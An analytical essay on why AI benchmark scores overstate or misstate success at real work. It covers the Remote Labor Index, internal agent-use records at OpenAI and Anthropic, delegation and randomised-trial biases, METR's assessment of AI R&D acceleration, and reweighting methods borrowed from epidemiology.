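Models that tie on a combined index can have different strengths within checkable work, so Fable 5.2's better results at Epoch don't necessarily mean it is much better at work that benchmarks can't check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 on software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's data tools require programming, and none of its five areas is mathematics.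 If the newer models have similar strengths, Fable 5.2 may do better at Epoch partly because of an advantage that automated benchmarks already measure. Comparing the two newer models on software engineering alone would be a quick way to test this.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they too thought it was bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. They left out industries such as government and real estate to measure the fields where the most advanced models will matter most. This choice of tasks is reasonable but differs from Epoch's, so readers have to decide which is closer to the work they care about.

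Some evidence also suggests that progress on checkable work carries over to work that only people can grade. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Epoch's average rose from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2, so if the tasks and rubric stayed the same, this model improved on both kinds of work. OpenAI's models did not show the same rise, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both averaging 65%. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

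### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, from 23 kinds of work, that professionals had already done for pay. People compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at its high effort setting. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so the low 2025 result did not mean that models would stay bad at work without an automated grader.

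The 2025 result also doesn't show that models failed mainly because programs can't check the work. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' summary quoted a breakdown of the early failures. In 45.6% of them, the work was below a professional standard, which usually takes a person to judge. But 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, and a program could detect many of these faults, such as a missing file or a video that stops halfway. Some of the rise may therefore come from better reliability on long jobs, without any improvement in taste or judgement. Sorting Fable 5.2's failures in the same way would show whether the mix has changed.

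Missing context is a weaker explanation here than at Epoch, because freelancers, like the models, usually work from a brief without inside knowledge. Project length probably matters more, since a paid project can easily take a professional several days. Evaluators could measure the effect of length by comparing the index with automatically graded tasks that take people equally long. METR's newer tasks may be long enough to compare with at least the shorter projects.

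The pass mark is one professional's work, and a second professional wouldn't match it on every project either. If the two were equally skilled and judges never declared a tie, the second would succeed about half the time. Ties count in the second professional's favour, so the rate would be higher, but probably below 100%. Fable 5.2's 41.3% could therefore be closer to ordinary professional work than it seems. Evaluators could test this by hiring a second freelancer for a sample of the projects and giving both results to judges who don't know which is which. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, which is a good reason to include such a baseline.

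### Why a fixed discount goes out of date

A simple rule for converting benchmark scores into success at real work, such as "subtract 30 points" or "divide by two", can quickly fail, as the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows.

The best models scored 2.5% on the freelance projects in 2025. Suppose they scored a hypothetical 80% on an automatically graded benchmark in October 2025 and 95% a year later. Subtracting the 2025 difference of 77.5 points from the later benchmark score would predict 17.5% on the freelance projects in 2026, and dividing by the 2025 ratio of 32 would predict 3%, but the actual score was 41.3%.

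Neither rule would work reliably even if the relationship between the two kinds of work never changed. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows why. It describes success as an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose the benchmark and the freelance projects have curves of the same shape, but the projects are harder by a fixed amount. If 80% on the benchmark corresponds to 2.5% on the projects, the curves give these results:

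| Benchmark score | Success on the projects | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 49 points |
| 80% | 2.5% | 78 points |
| 95% | 11% | 84 points |
| 99% | 39% | 60 points |

The difference first grows and then shrinks as models improve, although the projects are always harder by the same amount. Between the last two rows, which matter most in practice, the benchmark score rises by only 4 points while success on the projects more than triples. On a real benchmark, a few faulty tasks could hide that rise entirely. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered therefore gives very little information about how fast they are improving at harder work.

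The relative difficulty can also change. It may shrink if developers begin to train on freelance-style projects, or grow if they concentrate on work that a program can grade. The discount also has to depend on the model. A discount that was right for Fable 5.2 on the freelance projects would give about twice the correct figure for a model with the same benchmark score that did only as well as Opus 5.5 on the projects.

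An evaluator applying a discount should therefore state which model and month it comes from, and repeat at least a small human-graded test for each major release. Working on a scale like the index's, where a given difference in difficulty stays constant, and converting to percentages at the end is also safer. This still assumes that the two curves have the same shape, which the evaluator can check only by testing several models on both kinds of work.

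### How to isolate the effect of checkability

One study could include most of the comparisons suggested so far. The evaluator would take a random sample of real requests, give models and skilled newcomers the same information, and record how long the newcomers took. Experts would accept or reject each result without knowing who produced it. Someone else would decide in advance which requests a program could grade, but the experts would judge those results too, so that the same standard applied to every request.

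The results might look like this, with invented figures for requests of similar length:

| Share of work that experts accept | A program could grade it | Only people can grade it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

The model does 35 points worse on the work that only people can grade, but the newcomers also do 20 points worse. Some of the model's drop probably comes from things that make the work harder for everyone, such as vague instructions or demanding experts. The remaining 15 points are the best estimate of the model's particular weakness at this work. This subtraction assumes that a harder request lowers the scores of people and models by the same number of points, which the S-shaped curves above show may not be true. The evaluator should check whether the answer is similar on a scale that allows for this.

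The evaluator would use the full 35 points for the selection gap, because the whole shortfall affects a user who needs the work done, whatever its cause. The 15 points would matter to someone who wants to know whether training on checkable tasks is leaving models weak at everything else.

Such a study would have to be much larger than Epoch's. Using the figures in the table and treating all the results as independent, it would need about 150 requests of each kind for the 15-point difference to be twice its standard error. That is 300 requests in total, each with at least two results for experts to judge. The Remote Labor Index, with 240 projects, is close to that size, but it would need a second professional's work on each project and a matching set of checkable tasks.

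## What records of real use show, and why they are biased too

AI companies keep records of the tasks their own staff give to AI agents. These tasks come from real projects, with unclear requests and large codebases, and nobody has rewritten them to suit a grader. OpenAI and Google have published figures from such records, and the agents look much weaker in them than on benchmarks. But these tasks aren't a random sample of what staff do either, because employees usually delegate tasks they think the agent can do.

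### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents and how well the agents do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

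OpenAI explained its method in a September report with the same main title. An AI agent classified the tasks, estimating how long each would take a person and looking for evidence of whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It has since updated the method, so the details may differ for the November figures.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back some of the bias toward verifiable tasks. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can determine the outcome of 70. If agents succeed on 46% of those and 25% of the other 30, the true success rate is about 40%. The classifier is also a model, so experts should check its verdicts as they would any other model grader's.

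The result also depends on whether successes with human help count. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents would have succeeded on 35% of these tasks without help, and on more than 70% when assisted successes are included. The lower figure is the right one to compare with a benchmark, where the model works alone, but the higher one may matter more to a researcher who is willing to answer occasional questions.

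Success also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on OpenAI's figures, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Inference code is fairly easy to check, since an engineer can compare its output with the old version's and measure its speed, while deciding whether a training run is going well can take more judgement. Ease of checking therefore can't be the only influence on success, and it may not be the main one here. The coding tasks were probably longer and harder, and correcting for checkability alone would not account for that.

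Some other kinds of work barely appear in the records. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share. Researchers it interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. So choosing a research direction is rare in the records as well as in benchmarks, and it is rare in the records because people mostly do it themselves.

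### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do because they rely on benchmarks. He compares 80% time horizons from company records with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon the model would be expected to have on METR's tasks. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

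Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, meaning that agents there could do tasks only up to that length if they had to succeed four times out of five.

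Naam blames this partly on benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks, which is the selection gap. But a ratio of 33 could have several other causes, and his post lists three objections from critics.

**The index might be the wrong basis for extrapolation.** This is a good objection to the larger ratios. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September looks too long even for benchmark performance. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, roughly as METR found for some earlier models, 27 hours becomes about 7, which is still about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The objection therefore mostly rules out the ratio of 133, and the remaining gap is about as large as the one Naam finds when he compares the same models.

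**Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies.** Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This percentage isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which is much lower, because the two companies use different categories. A lead for Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark results. It could explain part of the difference between those ratios and the larger ones.

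**Some of the delegated tasks might be impossible.** A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to get a result that the data don't support. METR knows that most of its own tasks can be done because it pays people to do them. The success rates from OpenAI's records allow a rough test of how much this matters.

Two success rates are enough to draw the kind of curve METR uses to find a time horizon. The calculation below places them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two ranges on the logarithmic scale used for time horizons.

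| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, although estimating it requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks than the data cover. If 10% of the requests were impossible at every length, agents would have succeeded on 46/90, or 51%, of the possible tasks in the shorter range and 39% in the longer one. The 80% horizon for possible tasks would be 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, nearly three times the original figure. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon, because its raw success rate could never reach 80%.

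Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if half of the requests were impossible, the horizon for the rest would be about 4.5 hours, less than the 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) needed to close the gap. It would help if companies had people attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed, to find out how many can be done.

The same table shows how much the argument depends on using an 80% success threshold. Naam says the internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon grew only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth over the same period. METR's record 50% horizon of 27 hours is also only about 12 times the internal one, although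 the model that set the record may not be OpenAI's.

The two sources may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, they will be much shorter. In METR's own repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff. At that rate, a 12-minute task for an OpenAI researcher would take an outsider 1 to 3.6 hours, and the ratio of 33 would fall to between 2 and 7. The ratio of 12 at 50% success would fall to between 0.7 and 2.4, so the gap might disappear. This adjustment is based on a handful of issues in one repository, and the right figure for OpenAI could be very different. But the adjustment could matter more than any of the three objections above.

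Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of task a company can hand over without supervision. A manager at OpenAI cares how long its own staff, with all their context, would take, and by that measure the agents are reliable only on short tasks. The comparison is much weaker as a measure of the bias toward verifiable tasks, because the ratio also reflects impossible requests, missing context and two different ways of measuring human time.

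### How delegation changes the success rate

A success rate from company records covers only the tasks people chose to delegate to agents. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work, so the success rate can stay the same even when the agents are much better. The example below has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks. Researchers delegate a kind of task only if the agent succeeds at it at least 70% of the time.

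| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Success on medium tasks | 40% | 70% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Success if agents did all 300 tasks | 43% | 63% |
| Kinds of task that researchers delegate | Easy | Easy and medium |
| Success on delegated tasks | 80% | 80% |

The new model is better at everything, and it completes 160 tasks for the researchers instead of 80. Yet the recorded success rate is 80% for both models. The earlier identity for the selection gap also applies here if S = 1 means that a task was delegated. The gap between success on delegated tasks and success on all tasks falls from 37 points to 17 because researchers now keep less of the work for themselves.

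The bias can also go the other way. Suppose researchers who are new to the old model give it easy and medium tasks, and it succeeds on 60%. After a few months they learn to do the medium ones themselves, and the rate rises to 80% without any change in the model. The Rundown AI mentions this problem with OpenAI's results. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from better choices about what to delegate. Grouping tasks by length helps, but two-hour tasks can still vary in difficulty.

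When agents are plentiful, people may also become less selective about what they delegate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. The October average was 5.7 per researcher, and for more than two thirds of researchers the daily peak averaged four or more agents at once. Someone running several agents loses little if one fails, so it can make sense to try tasks that will probably fail. If the researchers in the example delegated all 300 tasks to the new model, its recorded success rate would be 63%. It would look worse than the old model, which had 80%, because people were using it for more tasks.

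One way to reduce this problem is to divide by all the work instead of just the delegated part. An Anthropic index that does this estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and tasks are weighted by the human time they take. When a researcher does a hard task instead of delegating it, this figure falls, whereas in OpenAI's records the task is missing. But the index measures how much people use Claude as well as how capable it is, so a capable model that nobody trusted would score close to zero. It also relies partly on ratings that Claude produces, which is a concern because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

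To measure ability separately, a company could have agents attempt a random sample of everything its researchers had to do that month, including the tasks they would have kept for themselves. It could also rerun the same requests on each new model. This would show whether newer models did better on those requests, but it would still cover only requests that somebody once thought suitable for an agent.

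### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial removes the delegation problem for every task in it, because chance decides which tasks a person may do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

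They didn't notice the slowdown. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Surveys of AI use may be unreliable for the same reason, including those that AI companies run on their own staff. For instance, a survey for OpenAI's November report found that the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. That suggests researchers value the agents highly, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work.

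The 19% figure is only of historical interest because the models have changed so much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study whose data suggest that newer models do speed developers up materially. But METR concluded that the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

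For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time by 50% on four of them and by 10% on the other six, an average of 26%. If the developer keeps three of the 50% tasks out of the study, the average for the remaining seven is 16%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for those seven, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

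When people expect AI to do well on a task, they are more likely to delegate it and less likely to let a researcher forbid AI on it. Company records therefore tend to include too many of these tasks, and the trial too few. An evaluator with both kinds of data could treat them as biased in roughly opposite directions, although the records measure how often agents succeed and the trial measures how much time people save.

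METR also found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. Suppose a developer needs an hour per task without AI, but can use agents to work on three tasks at once and finish them all in 90 minutes. Timing each task from start to finish would show a 50% slowdown, even though the developer is finishing twice as many tasks per hour.

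METR said it was changing this type of study and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of the transcripts of coding agents. Transcripts are easy to collect and include work that developers wouldn't submit to a trial. But they contain only the work people gave to agents, so they have the delegation problem that the trial was meant to solve. A trial could reduce the withholding of tasks by assigning AI access, for example by week, before developers know which tasks they will have. Developers unwilling to work without AI might still refuse to join.

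### Medical advice for members of the public

A model can also do well on a checkable task by itself but badly when people use it for the same task. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed in advance which conditions were relevant and what the patient should do next, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Each participant worked through scenarios with one of three language models, or with whatever they would normally use at home.

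When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

The difference of more than 60 points on conditions is a setting gap, the difference between success in a test and success in use. The selection of verifiable tasks can't explain it, because both cases used the same scenarios and agreed answers. A benchmark with perfectly representative medical questions and an error-free grader could still greatly overstate how much the model would help the public.

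The conversations show roughly where the 60 points were lost. The model mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of them. Close to half of the loss therefore came from conversations where it mentioned none, often because participants had left out important details. The rest came from participants failing to pick out the right suggestion from the others. Better medical knowledge would do little about either problem, but a model that asked more questions and gave one clear recommendation might do much better.

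Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. This is a cheap way to make a test more realistic, but the results did not predict the failures that real people had. The models in the trial, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the gap may be smaller today. Finding out would require repeating the trial with people, because testing the models alone couldn't show it.

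### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside evaluators seldom see a company's internal records, but in 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

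METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

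The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

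Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Public benchmark results can therefore understate how fast a company is improving because they leave out its best models.

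But the index consists of benchmark scores, so it would look the same if Anthropic's models had begun improving faster only on checkable work. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and said the link to broader real-world ability was uncertain. It also noted that models were nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described signs that this might come soon.

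METR had other evidence, but most of it is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR published its highest-level conclusions and disclosed what kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team could therefore have reached a different estimate from the same data.

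Earlier reviews show why outside access is still worth having. In May, METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers about how much AI helps them. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release.

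The problem with Anthropic's August risk report was its wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

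This mattered because Anthropic uses a threshold in this area as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Readers couldn't have worked this out from the public report. They now have METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's, but the detailed figures they can examine are still mostly benchmark scores.

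## Reweighting benchmark results to match the work of interest

Benchmark scores make up most of the public data on AI models, so it would be useful to adjust them to describe the work a reader cares about. Reweighting does this by counting some benchmark results more than others, so that the mix of tasks matches the mix in that work. Epidemiologists use the same methods to estimate how a treatment tested on one group of patients would work in another.

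### Carrying an HIV trial's result to other patients

In 1996 a US trial called ACTG 320 enrolled 1,156 people with HIV and randomly assigned them to a highly active new drug combination or a largely ineffective older one. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the trial gave a fair estimate of the drugs' effect on its own patients. But those patients weren't a random sample of everyone with HIV. If the drugs work better in some people than in others, and the trial enrolled too many of either, the effect in the wider population will differ from the trial's estimate.

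Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, adjusted the results of an HIV treatment trial to match the make-up of the US population infected with HIV in 2006. They found that the treatment still helped, but its benefit was 12% smaller than in the trial. Their estimate is right only if they measured and correctly modelled every characteristic that affected both who entered the trial and how well the treatment worked.

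In *Generalizing trial evidence to target populations in non-nested designs*, Li, Buchanan and Cole (2021) applied several methods to the same trial but looked at a different outcome, patients' counts of CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) after four weeks. In the trial, the new combination raised the count by 19 more than the old one did. For everyone living with HIV in the US, the estimated difference was 18 when they weighted the trial's patients, 14 when they used a regression model, and 15 when they combined the two.

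The methods' estimates differed much more for women, who made up only about a fifth of the trial. The effect among women in the trial was 24. For all US women with HIV, weighting gave about 39 and regression gave 25. The combined estimates fell in between, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 60. So these methods can extend a result to a new population, but only with enough data on the people who were under-represented.

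Reweighting a benchmark is harder in one respect, because it requires adjusting for more characteristics. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transporting*, a tutorial on these methods, that researchers who apply a difference in risk between two treatments to a new population need to adjust only for characteristics that change that difference. A benchmark score is one model's success rate, not a difference, so reweighting it requires adjusting for anything that makes tasks easier or harder.

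### Standardisation

Suppose an evaluator sorts tasks into three kinds. Fully specified tasks state exactly what to produce. Partly specified tasks leave the model to work out some of what to produce. Judgement tasks, such as choosing a research direction, cannot be checked quickly. The figures below are invented, and the success rates are already corrected for any grading gap.

| Kind of task | Share of benchmark | Share of real work | Model's success rate |
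|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Partly specified | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Judgement | 0% | 30% | Unknown |

The raw score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76%. It mostly reflects fully specified tasks, which the model does best but which make up less than a third of the real work.

Standardisation replaces the benchmark's shares with those of the real work:

standardised score = Σ q_k · s_k,

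where q_k is the share of target tasks that are of kind k, and s_k is the model's success rate on benchmark tasks of that kind. The benchmark has no judgement tasks, so for now the evaluator can only use the other two kinds. They make up 70% of the real work, which gives them shares of 30/70 and 40/70:

(30/70) × 80 + (40/70) × 60 = 68.6%.

The mix of tasks therefore made the raw score 7.4 points too high for this part of the work.

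*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses standardisation to solve a problem similar to the selection of verifiable tasks. The study rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles, but some prompts produce no acceptable rewrite. How often this happens depends on the question's difficulty, so the remaining set may contain too many easy questions. To correct this, the study groups questions by difficulty, measured by how well a range of models did on the originals, and gives each group the weight it had in the original benchmark.

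### Inverse-odds weights

Sorting tasks into groups works well with one or two features. With five features, such as length, field and amount of background needed, and three levels for each, there are 243 combinations, and a benchmark of 100 tasks would leave most of them empty. **Inverse-odds weights** avoid this by using a model to predict how likely a task with given features is to come from the benchmark.

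The evaluator collects a random sample of real tasks, labels them in the same way as the benchmark's tasks, and puts both sets in one list. Let B be 1 for a benchmark task and 0 for a real one. Nobody has to run the model on the real tasks, because only their features matter. A benchmark task with features x gets the weight

w(x) = P(B=0 | x) / P(B=1 | x),

and the estimate is the weighted average of the benchmark results:

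weighted score = Σ w(x_j)·y_j / Σ w(x_j),

where y_j is 1 if the model succeeded on benchmark task j and 0 if it failed. Tasks that are common in real work but rare in the benchmark get large weights.

With 100 benchmark tasks and a sample of 100 real ones, the example looks like this:

| Kind of task | Benchmark tasks | Real tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 80 | 30 | 30/80 = 0.375 |
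| Partly specified | 20 | 40 | 40/20 = 2 |
| Judgement | 0 | 30 | 30/0, undefined |

The model succeeded on 64 of the 80 fully specified tasks and 12 of the 20 partly specified ones, so the weighted score is (0.375 × 64 + 2 × 12) / (0.375 × 80 + 2 × 20) = 48/70, or 68.6%. The two methods always agree when there is a single label, but they can differ when the evaluator uses many features and a model to estimate the odds.

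The weights are easy to check, since the weighted benchmark should have about the same mix of features as the real tasks. Webster-Clark and colleagues illustrate this check with a trial of two chemotherapies for breast cancer. Only 25.6% of the trial's patients were over 60, compared with 60.1% of their target population. Their first weights failed to balance age properly, but weights from a more detailed model brought the share of over-60s to 59.0%. The estimated difference in six-year risk of death rose from 1.3 percentage points in the trial to 2.4 in the target population, although both confidence intervals included zero.

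They also had to merge categories in their data, because the trial had recorded some tumour characteristics less finely than the cancer registry that supplied the target population. An evaluator would face this problem with almost any benchmark, because benchmark builders rarely label tasks by how much each task leaves unspecified.

### The doubly robust combination

Another approach is to build a model that predicts success from a task's features, then average its predictions over the real tasks. This is the regression method that Li and colleagues used. If the predictions are wrong, so is the estimate. A **doubly robust** estimate adds a correction, which is the weighted average of the prediction errors on the benchmark:

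estimate = average of m(x_i) over real tasks + Σ w(x_j)·(y_j − m(x_j)) / Σ w(x_j),

where m(x) is the predicted chance of success and the sums cover the benchmark tasks. The structure is the same as in prediction-powered inference, except that the errors are now weighted to match the real work.

Suppose the prediction model is right about fully specified tasks but predicts 70% success on partly specified ones, where the true rate is 60%. Its predictions average 74.3% over the real tasks of these two kinds. On the benchmark, its predictions for partly specified tasks are 10 points too high. These tasks carry 40/70 of the weight, so the correction is −5.7 points and the estimate is again 68.6%.

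If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the errors within each kind average to zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 68.6%. The estimate is therefore right if either the predictions or the weights are right. But if the predictions are wrong in this way and the evaluator also weights every benchmark task equally, the correction is only −2 points and the estimate is 72.3%.

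*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) tested the combination on 1-to-100 ratings of chatbot conversations. In one experiment, the researchers had ratings mostly for conversations in which the study had asked users to discuss controversial topics, and some ratings were missing, not at random. They wanted to estimate the average rating for conversations without such guidance. GPT-5 stood in for the human raters, so they knew the true average.

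| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1.3 |
| Reweighting alone | 25.5 |
| Regression | 0.8 |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 |

Reweighting alone was far less accurate than making no correction. The weights depended on the text of the conversations, and Guerdan and colleagues note that weights estimated from such complex data can vary wildly. Unlike the formula above, theirs also doesn't divide by the total weight, so weights that are too small or too large overall shift the whole estimate. This may explain much of the error. In a second experiment, with human ratings of harmfulness on a four-point scale, the errors were 0.10 with no correction, 0.17 with reweighting and 0.02 with the doubly robust method.

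These results favour the doubly robust method, provided the evaluator estimates the weights carefully. Guerdan and colleagues got better results when they estimated each weight directly instead of dividing one estimated probability by another. With a few clear labels, as in the three-kind example, simple standardisation is easier to explain and should do just as well.

### Tasks of the same kind must be equally hard

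All three methods assume that benchmark tasks and real tasks with the same label are equally hard for the model:

P(success | kind k, benchmark) = P(success | kind k, real work).

This is a strong assumption. Benchmark builders rewrite tasks to make them self-contained and checkable, so a partly specified benchmark task is probably easier than a typical partly specified request from a colleague. If the model succeeded on only 45% of the real partly specified requests, its true success rate across the two kinds would be 60%. Reweighting would have reduced the error from 16 points to 8.6, but the remaining error could not be detected from the data.

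Tasks with the same broad label can differ greatly in difficulty. Codex passed 82% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench but 23% of those in *Agents' Last Exam*. An evaluator who used "command-line task" as a label would be assuming that the two sets are equally hard.

Finer labels make the assumption more plausible, but they make it harder to find a match for every real task. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) takes this to the extreme by weighting individual prompts to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. The method relies on the fact that a given model's expected score depends only on which prompts it receives. But two benchmarks seldom share any prompts, so the method also needs a statistical model of which prompts are similar, and it has to assume that similar prompts are equally hard.

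The only direct check is to try the model on some real tasks of each kind and have people judge the results. Even with 50 real tasks, a comparison with the example's 20 partly specified benchmark tasks would have a margin of error of about 25 points on the difference in success rates. An evaluator who has 50 judged real tasks of that kind would do better to use the success rate on those tasks instead of the benchmark's.

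The grading gap needs correcting separately for each kind of task. Suppose the automated grader overstates success by 5 points on fully specified tasks and by 15 on partly specified ones, making the grading gap in the raw score 7 points. Reweighting gives more weight to the partly specified tasks, so the gap grows to 10.7 points. An evaluator who reweighted uncorrected scores would therefore reduce the bias from the benchmark's task mix but increase the grading error.

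### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few tasks. In the example, 20 partly specified tasks carry 57% of the weight. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the **effective sample size**, usually credited to Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

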